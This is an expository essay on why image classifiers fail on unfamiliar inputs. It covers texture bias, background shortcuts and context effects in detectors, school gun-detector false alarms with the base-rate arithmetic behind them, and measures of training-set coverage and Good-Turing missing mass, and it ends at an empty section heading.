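Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this preference in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected photographs of objects in 16 everyday categories and pictures of textures from the same categories, such as a patch of elephant skin. A style-transfer program repainted the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64.

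Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, and three other CNNs in between 17% and 43%.

To find out whether the design or the data caused this, they repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. The design could therefore learn a shape rule, but the original data had not required one. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 60%. Training on both kinds of image and finishing on ordinary photographs raised that accuracy to just under 77%.

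They also tested a modified ResNet-50 whose features each depended on a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the normal network. On the repainted images, the modified network's figure was 10%. A network can evidently do fairly well on ImageNet using tiny patches, even with no information about how they fit together.

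### Texture or local shape?

Later researchers have found several problems with the test behind the well-known 2018 result. The repainted images have the wrong texture in the background as well as on the object. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on repainted images does. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape share doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. A network whose labels match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same share as one with 80% and 20%. When they tested ordinary CNNs with all of ImageNet's labels available, the networks' labels matched the shape in 4% of the 2018 images, the texture in 21%,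 and neither in the rest.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. They disturbed an object's overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives the accuracy of the networks and the people as a percentage of their own accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

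| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost most of it when the local shapes were broken up. Better training more than doubled the accuracy it kept in the second case, with no change to the network's design. The last row shows a network that learned to match images with captions, and its figures are close to those for people. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture, which again suggests that the training data strongly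 influence which features a network uses.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. To compare like with like, they first measured how well simple image statistics separated the categories. Let $J$ be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

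$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs to remove texture and warped them to disturb shape, then compared the effects at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so they conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape. Vision transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part from the first layer, mostly lost less accuracy than the CNNs under both changes. At one typical setting, the transformers kept an average of 84% of their original accuracy after blurring, while the CNNs kept 68%.

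Part of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as shape. A blur that wipes out fur also softens whiskers and the edges of small parts, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. In their own measurements, this kind of blur preserved shape less well than the smoothing filter they chose. Both sets of results are consistent with CNNs depending heavily on small-scale detail. On the 2018 images, where shape and texture conflict, ordinary networks still tend to classify by texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found the same tendency in its baseline network, while networks trained using event-camera data, which consist largely of edges, relied more on shape.

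The dispute matters less at the entrance than one might expect, because a cat tattoo has the shape of a cat, with an outline and intact local parts, and a well-shaded one also has something like fur. A classifier that used only shape would get the leopard-print sofa right but could still call the tattoo a cat. Training on repainted images might even make this mistake more common, if it makes the classifier better at recognising drawn animals. A person can tell it is a tattoo because the cat is flat, too small for the arm it is on, and surrounded by skin that continues under the ink. None of these experiments tested whether networks use such evidence.

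### Animals in unfamiliar places

A classifier can also use an object's surroundings as a shortcut. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial tagging service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" tested how well a classifier works in new places, using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The collection has 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 kinds of animal plus empty frames. A network was trained on pictures taken at ten of these places on even-numbered days, then tested on pictures from the same places on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine places that were not in its training data. With empty frames left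 out, it mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so that probably doesn't explain the difference.

Next they cropped the images to a box around each animal. The error rates fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, which cut the gap from 22 points to about 11. Background therefore seems to account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Lighting and camera angle also differ between places, and even a tight box contains some background. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* describes annual contests, starting in 2018, whose organisers kept the test cameras out of the training set for this reason. Researchers still use Beery's images to test transfer between regions, as in *WildIng* (2026).

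The software at the entrance already crops its images, which should help with unfamiliar backgrounds. But the tattooed woman's arm and body are also background to the cat, and they are the best evidence that the cat is a tattoo. A tighter crop removes that evidence. Training the classifier to ignore context isn't a sufficient fix, because the right answer sometimes depends on context.

### The tank story

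Writers often illustrate shortcuts with a story about the United States Army, in which a neural network was trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on held-out photographs but failed in the field. All the photographs with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to recognise the weather instead is unverified. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, how many photographs there were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud. The story probably began with a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about detecting tanks in photographs. Edward Fredkin,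 a computer scientist in the audience, later recalled suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but there is no sign that anybody confirmed this. A similar story, about a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, comes from a real experiment, but the researchers had deliberately trained that classifier badly to see whether people would notice.

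The essay also argues that this failure is unlikely today, since developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks that have already learned from a wide range of photographs. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, writing for the company Aligned AI, nevertheless produced it deliberately. They took a CLIP vision transformer, already trained on a large number of captioned images, and fine-tuned it on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests. The model separated the training pictures perfectly. On new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, the half it ranked as more tank-like contained more pictures without tanks than with them.

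The company's software then searched for a second rule that also fit the training labels, and displayed the new pictures on which the two rules disagreed most. A person could see at once which rule was about tanks, and a classifier built on that rule sorted the new pictures correctly. The company was describing its own product, used 30 pictures per demonstration, and gave no error rates or detailed description of the method. Still, the example shows that prior training on varied images doesn't always prevent a shortcut, at least when the shortcut fits the new training set perfectly.

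### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) found that extra context can confuse an object detector, so processing the whole scene may not be enough for it to put a tattoo in its proper context. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various positions in a photograph of a living room. At many positions, a version of Faster R-CNN that was among the best detectors of the time did not detect the elephant, and at one it labeled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and label a chair as a couch.

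They repeated this with 29 images, moving a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. They compared the detector's boxes before and after, on a scale where 1 meant that every original box was still there with the same label and position. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. When they left out positions where the pasted object overlapped an original one, the figure was 4.5%. Much of the effect therefore came from the pasted object covering others, but some of it involved objects that the pasted one didn't touch.

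Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that features from neighbouring objects get mixed together. In one picture, another detector, YOLOv3, labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat", and when they put random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog". The features that a detector computes for a box also depend on pixels outside it, so an object's label depends partly on what is nearby.

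Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the unnaturally sharp edges of a pasted object may be enough to put the pictures outside the training distribution. An elephant in a living room is also a strange combination, although they saw similar errors after copying an object to another position in its own photograph. Their numbers don't apply to tattoos, because ink on skin has no cut edges. The mixing of features probably still occurs, since any box around the woman's forearm contains both arm and cat, and the detector has to derive a label from both.

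### People see the cat too

One could object that people do the same thing. Anyone who looks at the tattoo sees a cat, almost involuntarily. In a further experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape in the repainted images and click on the texture, but they still chose the shape a substantial part of the time. A guard who saw only a close crop of the forearm and had a second and a half to press one of four buttons might well press "cat".

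Recognising the cat is no mistake, as the objection says, but a guard with a normal view of the entrance would also report that a person had come in. The guard knows what a tattoo is, can see whose arm it is on, and understands that the firm wants to know who entered the building. None of the experiments above tested people on tattoos, but probably few guards would report a stray cat.

The classifier outputs a single label, and its training never required it to distinguish a picture of a cat from a real one. Its features may still differ between ink and fur. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's inner layers carried information about shape even though texture determined the output. The same could be true of the signs that a cat is only drawn. The last layer could then use those signs to label a tattooed person "person", but only if the training loss had depended on it,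 which it never did because the training set contained no tattooed people.

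## What do errors in deployed surveillance systems show?

Researchers know what their networks learned from because they chose the images, but security companies rarely publish the images they train on. The public mostly hears about a system's mistake after it has frightened someone. In one of the best-documented cases, a gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a boy with a bag of crisps.

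### The alert at Kenwood High School

The county's schools began using Omnilert, a gun detector from a company of the same name, in 2023. It analyzes pictures from ordinary security cameras. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, such systems label each object in a video frame as, for example, a dog, human or potential gun, and send pictures with apparent guns to people to check.

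On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos from his coach. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts at 7:04 p.m., when the surveillance software issued an alert. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police officer who worked with them had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the response should have ended there. But the principal had also received the alert, and at 7:17 she reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

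IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises the students' later legal complaint. The students allege that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved it before the district saw it, and that the three officials who cancelled it had recognised the crisps. More than ten minutes afterwards, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer. At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

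The four students, all Black, sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its police department and its school district, as Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. The complaint also names the principal and individual officers. The students allege false arrest, negligence and violations of their constitutional rights. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

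At first, Omnilert and the school district said the software had worked. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun and the system "operated as designed". Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the system was supposed to send an alert and let people take a look. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised. In a statement included in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company said that what happened to the students "should not have happened". It also said that it sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun would be worse, and that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. The district declined to comment on the lawsuit.

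The classifier mislabelled a boy with crisps as a boy with a gun, although "operated as designed" is a fair description if the product is the whole procedure of flagging and checking. Separately, people acted on an alert that their colleagues had already cancelled. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while school officials say she didn't know about it.

### What the Inspector General found

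Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained, and it published its findings in November 2025. According to later news reports, the office said that the position of Allen's hand set off the alert and that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false.

The first claim accurately reports what the investigators wrote. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, quotes them as saying that the software did not treat a crisp packet as a threat. They blamed the student's "hand movement, including its position and angle", and described an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near the hip or pocket. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the same finding. Allen's own account in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025)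 is consistent with this. He said he was holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reports that an officer made a similar guess on body-camera footage, telling the boys that it must have been the way they were eating.

It is unclear whether the investigators were right about the cause. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the bag, along with other problems in the image, had made the bag look like a gun, which gives the bag a much larger part than the investigators did. Looking at the picture can't settle the question, because a person who sees a suspicious hand can't tell whether the network responded to the same thing. A better test would be to run the frame through the network again with the bag blanked out, and then with the hand blanked out, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with the cat that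 a detector had called a zebra. The news accounts of the investigation mention no such test. Both explanations may be partly right, since the network could report a gun only when it detects both a hand in a certain position and something shiny or dark in it. If nearly every gun in the training images was in somebody's hand, the hand would have been a useful feature to learn.

The claim that 99% of alerts were false positives goes further than the finding behind it. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that the Inspector General found this rate. When the findings came out, the Banner reported that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, attributes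 the 99% claim to the students' side, who cite the Inspector General.

An alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police. The software may correctly detect the pistol on a police officer's belt, or a replica in a school play, and staff can ignore the alert. Police can also respond to an alert and find no weapon. This happened at Parkville High School on 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident in the same district, when police searched the school over another Omnilert alert, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of reported failures. So the share of alerts that required the police isn't the same as the share that were correct. Still, most of those thousands of alerts were surely false, because it's hard to believe that staff saw real guns in a large part of them and didn't call the police. Nobody has published an exact percentage.

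The students allege that Omnilert's monitoring team approves alerts before the district sees them. If so, the thousands of alerts had already passed one human check, and the software itself would have raised more false alarms than the district saw.

The investigators also found no evidence of racial bias, a finding Allen's grandfather disputes. According to the Banner, they reasoned that the software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. This argument is weak on its own, because a network that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes with some people than with others. For example, a dark object may be harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. One false alert doesn't show bias either. Testing for bias would require comparing false-alert rates between groups, and the news accounts don't give those rates.

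### Why nearly all alerts can be false

Almost all of a very accurate detector's alerts can be false if the object it is built to detect is rare enough. Suppose cameras record 10 million objects, one of which is a gun. The detector catches 90% of guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in 100,000. It will raise about 100 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. About 99% of the alerts are false, although the detector classifies about 99.999% of the objects correctly.

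In general, let $\pi$ be the share of objects that are guns, $s$ the share of guns that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless objects that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alert is about a real gun is

$$\Pr(\text{gun} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 10^{-7}$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 10^{-5}$, this comes to 0.9%. Catching every gun instead of nine in ten would raise it only to 1%. Reducing the false flags helps far more, but even a hundredfold improvement leaves about half of the alerts false:

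| Harmless objects wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |

A developer might not foresee a gun detector's false alerts in schools if the company tests it on equal numbers of gun pictures and harmless ones. Nearly every alert in that test will be true, even if the pictures look just like those from the schools. With 10,000 of each, the test would probably produce no false alerts.

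The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That is an advocate's figure, but it fits with thousands of alerts over two years. The district says that Omnilert uses more than 7,000 cameras, and the Inspector General counted 9,500. At 12 a day, the average camera gives a false alert roughly once every two years, so a buyer who tested one camera for a month would probably see none.

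So a figure of 99% false alerts would not show that Omnilert's classifier is bad, or that crisps were unlike anything in its training set. In the invented example, the 100 false alerts could come from ordinary objects, each with a tiny chance of looking like a gun in an unlucky frame. They could equally come from one rare kind of object that was absent from the training data and triggers an alert every time.

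A company can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold score for an alert, but its software will then miss more guns. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor of the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is also suing Omnilert, because its software was running there and raised no alert. Omnilert says the gun was never visible to the cameras in question. If so, the case provides little evidence about the classifier, since a lower threshold can't find a gun that isn't in the picture. The lawsuit still helps explain why a company would choose to send too many alerts and leave people to sort them.

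### The people who check the alerts

Human review could make the base-rate problem manageable, since a dozen false alerts a day would be acceptable for the sake of catching a gun if people could dismiss each one in seconds. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. If they recognised the crisps, as the students say, the material they reviewed contained enough evidence for the right answer. Omnilert's monitoring team had apparently looked at the same scene and approved the alert.

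The later errors were mostly in how people sent and handled the alert, not in the computer vision. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone. The Inspector General's investigators thought that zooming in on the student's hand could make a user miss the cancellation message. They couldn't confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people get alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district says that it retrained all administrators in November 2025 and will adopt the recommendations.

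Someone also needed to check the picture before officers drew their guns. Len Kamdang, one of the students' lawyers, told Kelleher that every officer had a photograph of a boy holding crisps. If that is true, several people had already seen the picture labelled "gun", and they seem to have trusted the label over the picture. They may also have assumed that somebody else had checked.

ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, monitors the cameras at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. During the same school year, its software flagged a student carrying a clarinet, and the school went into lockdown, as Jacobs describes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. ZeroEyes employs analysts who are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone alerts a school or the police. Jacobs concludes that this human review apparently failed.

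The analysts' working conditions may make such mistakes more likely. ZeroEyes told Undark that analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so they first see an image that the software has already labeled a gun. They don't see what happened beforehand, such as a student carrying an instrument case across the yard. Undark also reports that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds, which leaves analysts little time to reconsider.

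Even a careful person might have mistaken the clarinet for a gun. After the lockdown, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student was aiming the clarinet like a rifle, although the principal didn't explicitly say so. If so, the student's pose contributed to the alert as much as the object did. According to the Inspector General, the same was true of the alert at Kenwood.

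When 99% of alerts are false, a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking will be right 99% of the time. Reviewers who know this may stop looking closely, while those who fear missing a real gun may approve anything doubtful. Sending every alert to a person also differs from letting the classifier abstain, because the software forwards each image it classifies as showing a gun, whether its confidence is high or low.

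### A face on a bus

Crisps and clarinets are real objects, not depictions. The closest deployed example to the cat tattoo comes from traffic policing in China.

On 21 November 2018, a facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly identified Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker after detecting her face in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. Dong was the chair of Gree Electric, China's biggest maker of air conditioners. The system put her picture on a street-side screen that displays jaywalkers, according to South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018) adds that the screen also showed her government ID and gave her surname as "Ju". The local police admitted the error on Weibo, as Tang reported in *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO,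 Charges Her With Jaywalking* (2018). They deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system.

Apart from the misspelt surname, the system identified Dong's face correctly, but it wrongly treated the picture as Dong herself standing in the road. Naming a face, like labelling a cat, doesn't require a network to tell a picture from the real thing. Such a system names a face by comparing it with stored photographs, so a large, well-lit photograph on a bus may have been about as easy an input as it ever received. The Ningbo error therefore needn't have involved anything unlike the training data.

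The system lacked liveness detection, a check that a face belongs to a living person who is present rather than to a picture. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* makes the same point. The police never explained what they had changed, and Engadget doubted that they could have done much. A plausible fix would be to ignore any face inside the outline of a vehicle, which would also exclude passengers, who are not jaywalking. This fix would rely on context, as a guard does with the tattoo, but the system could still mistake a face on a wall poster or shopping bag for a person.

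Some systems should flag a likeness of an object as well as the object itself. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", and evidently counts the fakes as successes. A school will usually want to know about a replica pistol.

### What outsiders can't tell

The Ningbo case shows that a deployed system can mistake a picture of a person for a real one, but not how often this happens. Newspapers reported it because the woman in the bus advertisement was famous enough for people to recognise the error. If the advertisement had shown an unknown model, the system might have matched her to nobody or fined a stranger who looked like her, and neither would have made the news. Mistaking crisps or a clarinet for a gun is likewise more newsworthy than mistaking an umbrella or a drill for one.

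Better figures are unlikely to appear soon. Jacobs writes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms, and that the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave reporters no count of confirmed threats. Maryland is conducting a two-year official study of weapon detection in its schools, but the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that the published reports will omit specific information about individual schools and school systems. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in real use.

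Even a complete list of errors wouldn't show why they happened, because the companies' training sets aren't public. According to Jacobs, ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, but that doesn't show which harmless objects it learned from. The New Republic quotes Omnilert's claim that its product can tell guns from "cell phones, hand tools, common office objects and more", but it's unclear whether "and more" includes crisps.

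This matters because two quite different stories fit the Kenwood alert. In one, the training set contained almost no pictures of people holding shiny, crumpled bags after dark, so the input was OOD and the network's answer was more or less an accident. In the other, the training set contained thousands of them, and in this particular frame a bag and a pistol simply produced nearly the same pixels. That would be an ordinary confusion between similar objects, of the sort that any classifier makes on its own test set. More pictures of crisps might prevent the first kind of error, while the second would call for a sharper camera or a few more seconds of video. The reported confidence of 90% doesn't help to choose between them, because a network can be confident in either situation. (People can also design patterns to mislead a detector, which is a different problem from a tattoo that does so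 by accident.)

Omnilert could probably find out what caused the Kenwood error by searching its training images for the closest matches to the frame and by testing the network on altered copies with a different bag, a different hand or better lighting. Outsiders can't run these tests because they have only the news story and perhaps a blurred picture.

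## How much of what a camera will see can a training set cover?

A company that has its own training images can find out what they lack before a false alarm occurs by counting the images of each kind. Coverage is the extent to which a training set contains enough examples of each kind of input the classifier will receive in use. To measure it, someone has to decide what counts as a kind and how many examples are enough.

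### Counting combinations

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, describe each item in a dataset by a few attributes, such as a person's sex and age group. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. The coverage of a pattern $S$ in a dataset $D$ is the number of items that match it:

$$\text{cov}(S, D) = |\{x \in D : x \text{ matches } S\}|.$$

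If this number is below a chosen threshold, the pattern is uncovered. They suggest about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics for how many members of a subgroup a sample needs, but this may not be enough for a neural network.

Suppose the security firm finds 875 training images of people with a picture of a cat or dog on their skin, on their shirt or on a poster beside them. It sorts the images by animal, surface and distance from the camera. The counts are invented.

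| Depicted animal | Surface | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Skin | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | Shirt | 140 | 60 |
| Cat | Poster | 210 | 90 |
| Dog | Skin | 40 | 8 |
| Dog | Shirt | 120 | 35 |
| Dog | Poster | 160 | 12 |

Each value seems to have enough images on its own, and even skin, the rarest, has 48. The gaps appear only in combinations of values. No image shows a cat on skin, only eight show any animal on skin from a distance, and only 12 show a dog on a poster from a distance.

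Asudeh and colleagues call these maximal uncovered patterns, meaning that each is uncovered but becomes covered if you drop any one of its conditions. "Cat on skin, near" is also uncovered, but listing it would be redundant because cats on skin are missing at every distance.

Thirty pictures of distant cat tattoos would bring every pair of values up to the threshold, but the firm would still have no close-up of a cat tattoo. It can easily collect the 100 more images it needs to have 30 of each of the 12 full combinations. But with ten attributes of five values each, there are almost 9.8 million full combinations, and 30 images of each would come to 293 million. Some combinations never occur, so someone who knows the subject has to remove them from the list.

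The same thing happens in real data. Asudeh and colleagues examined records of 6,889 people from an American dataset on reoffending, using sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of only 10, every individual attribute value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved just two attributes. For example, the data contained two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended.

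They then trained a simple classifier, a decision tree, on this data without the 100 Hispanic women. Its overall accuracy was 76%, but on a test group of 20 Hispanic women it was below 50%. When they left out women of "other races" instead, accuracy on that group was 39%, and for men of "other races" it was 59%. These test groups may be too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the difference between them illustrates that a gap in the data does less harm when the missing cases resemble the ones that remain. For example, a classifier may still correctly label a person with a tractor tattoo even if its training data included no such tattoos.

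### Combinatorial coverage

Researchers at the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the problem from software testing. According to *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), most software failures depend on one or two settings, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. Testers can therefore catch many faults by trying every pair of values at least once rather than every full combination.

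The $t$-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset is the share of all valid combinations of $t$ values that occur in it at least once. If $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the data and $U^t$ the set of all valid ones, then

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

The firm's table has 16 possible pairs of values: six of animal and surface, four of animal and distance, and six of surface and distance. Fifteen of them occur, so two-way coverage is 94%, even though the cat on skin is missing. Ten of the 12 full combinations occur, so three-way coverage is 83%.

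A few well-chosen test cases can cover every pair. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), nine test cases out of 34 contain every valid pair. Large collections that nobody designed to cover every pair often fail to do so. Kuhn and colleagues report that nearly 7,500 tests of software for a NASA mission missed some pairs. *PathOPEN* (2026), a collection of microscope images curated by pathologists, covers 41 of 104 possible combinations of its descriptive data.

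For a camera, the share of all conceivable combinations matters less than the share of those that it actually meets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives it as

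$$\text{SDCC}^t = 1 - \frac{|E^t \cap D^t|}{|E^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the training data and $E^t$ the set met in use. A value of 0 means that every combination met in use also occurs in training, and 1 means that none does. If the depictions at the entrance in one week are a nearby cat tattoo and some shirts with dogs on them, both near and far, they contain eight different pairs. One of the eight is missing from the training set, so the measure is 0.125. It would stay at 0.125 whether one tattooed woman had walked in or a hundred, because it counts combinations and ignores how often each occurs.

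It isn't settled whether such measures predict errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* reports a correlation between coverage and test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and presents it as evidence against an earlier claim by Li and colleagues that there was none. Handwritten digits are among the simplest images, so a security firm can conclude little from this result.

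### Estimating what is missing

A table of combinations is useful only if somebody can list the attributes in advance. Statisticians have another method for estimating how much is missing, without listing what is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

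Suppose each image belongs to one kind, and kind $k$ has probability $p_k$. After $n$ images, the missing mass is the total probability of the kinds that haven't turned up:

$$M_0 = \sum_{k \,:\, \text{not yet seen}} p_k.$$

This is also the chance that the next image will be of a new kind. Nobody knows the $p_k$, but the Good-Turing estimate needs only the number of kinds seen exactly once, written $\Phi_1$:

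$$\widehat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

This works because the images that would have been new if they had arrived last are exactly those whose kind occurs once in the collection. Their share of the collection is $\Phi_1/n$. If 60,000 kinds occur exactly once in a million images, about 6% of new images will be of a kind that the collection lacks.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ for $n$ independent images, even in the worst case. With a million images, the typical error is therefore below 0.08 percentage points.

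The estimate is rough when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the estimate was 3/15, or 0.20. That was close to the 0.21 used as the true value, but one more meaning seen once would have raised the estimate by almost 0.07. A firm that sorts a few hundred images by hand can also expect a rough estimate.

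The firm can also use the counts to estimate how many new kinds it would find by collecting more images. If it adds $tn$ images to its $n$, the Good-Toulmin estimate is $t\Phi_1 - t^2\Phi_2 + t^3\Phi_3 - \dots$, where $\Phi_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. If 25,000 kinds occur twice and 14,000 three times, another 100,000 images ($t = 0.1$) should contain about $6{,}000 - 250 + 14$, or 5,764, new kinds. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable when the new collection is larger than the old one.

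All of this assumes that the images, including the next one, are drawn independently from one unchanging population. If the firm downloaded its images from the web, the 6% applies to the next image from the web, not the next one from the entrance.

Successive video frames are not independent. If a camera records a tattooed woman in 40 successive frames, her kind appears 40 times in the collection, although she walked in once. With many such sequences, hardly any kinds appear exactly once, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the camera has recorded very few people. The firm should count visits instead of frames.

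The answer also depends on how finely the firm divides images into kinds. Almost every image is new if each pattern of clothing counts as a separate kind, but if "person" is a single kind, one pedestrian in the training set covers it. A classifier also labels many images of new kinds correctly, so the missing mass is not the same as an error rate.

Finally, the estimate is for all the missing kinds combined, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) emphasises, so the firm can't use it to work out how common cat tattoos are.

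### One cat tattoo in 200,000 images

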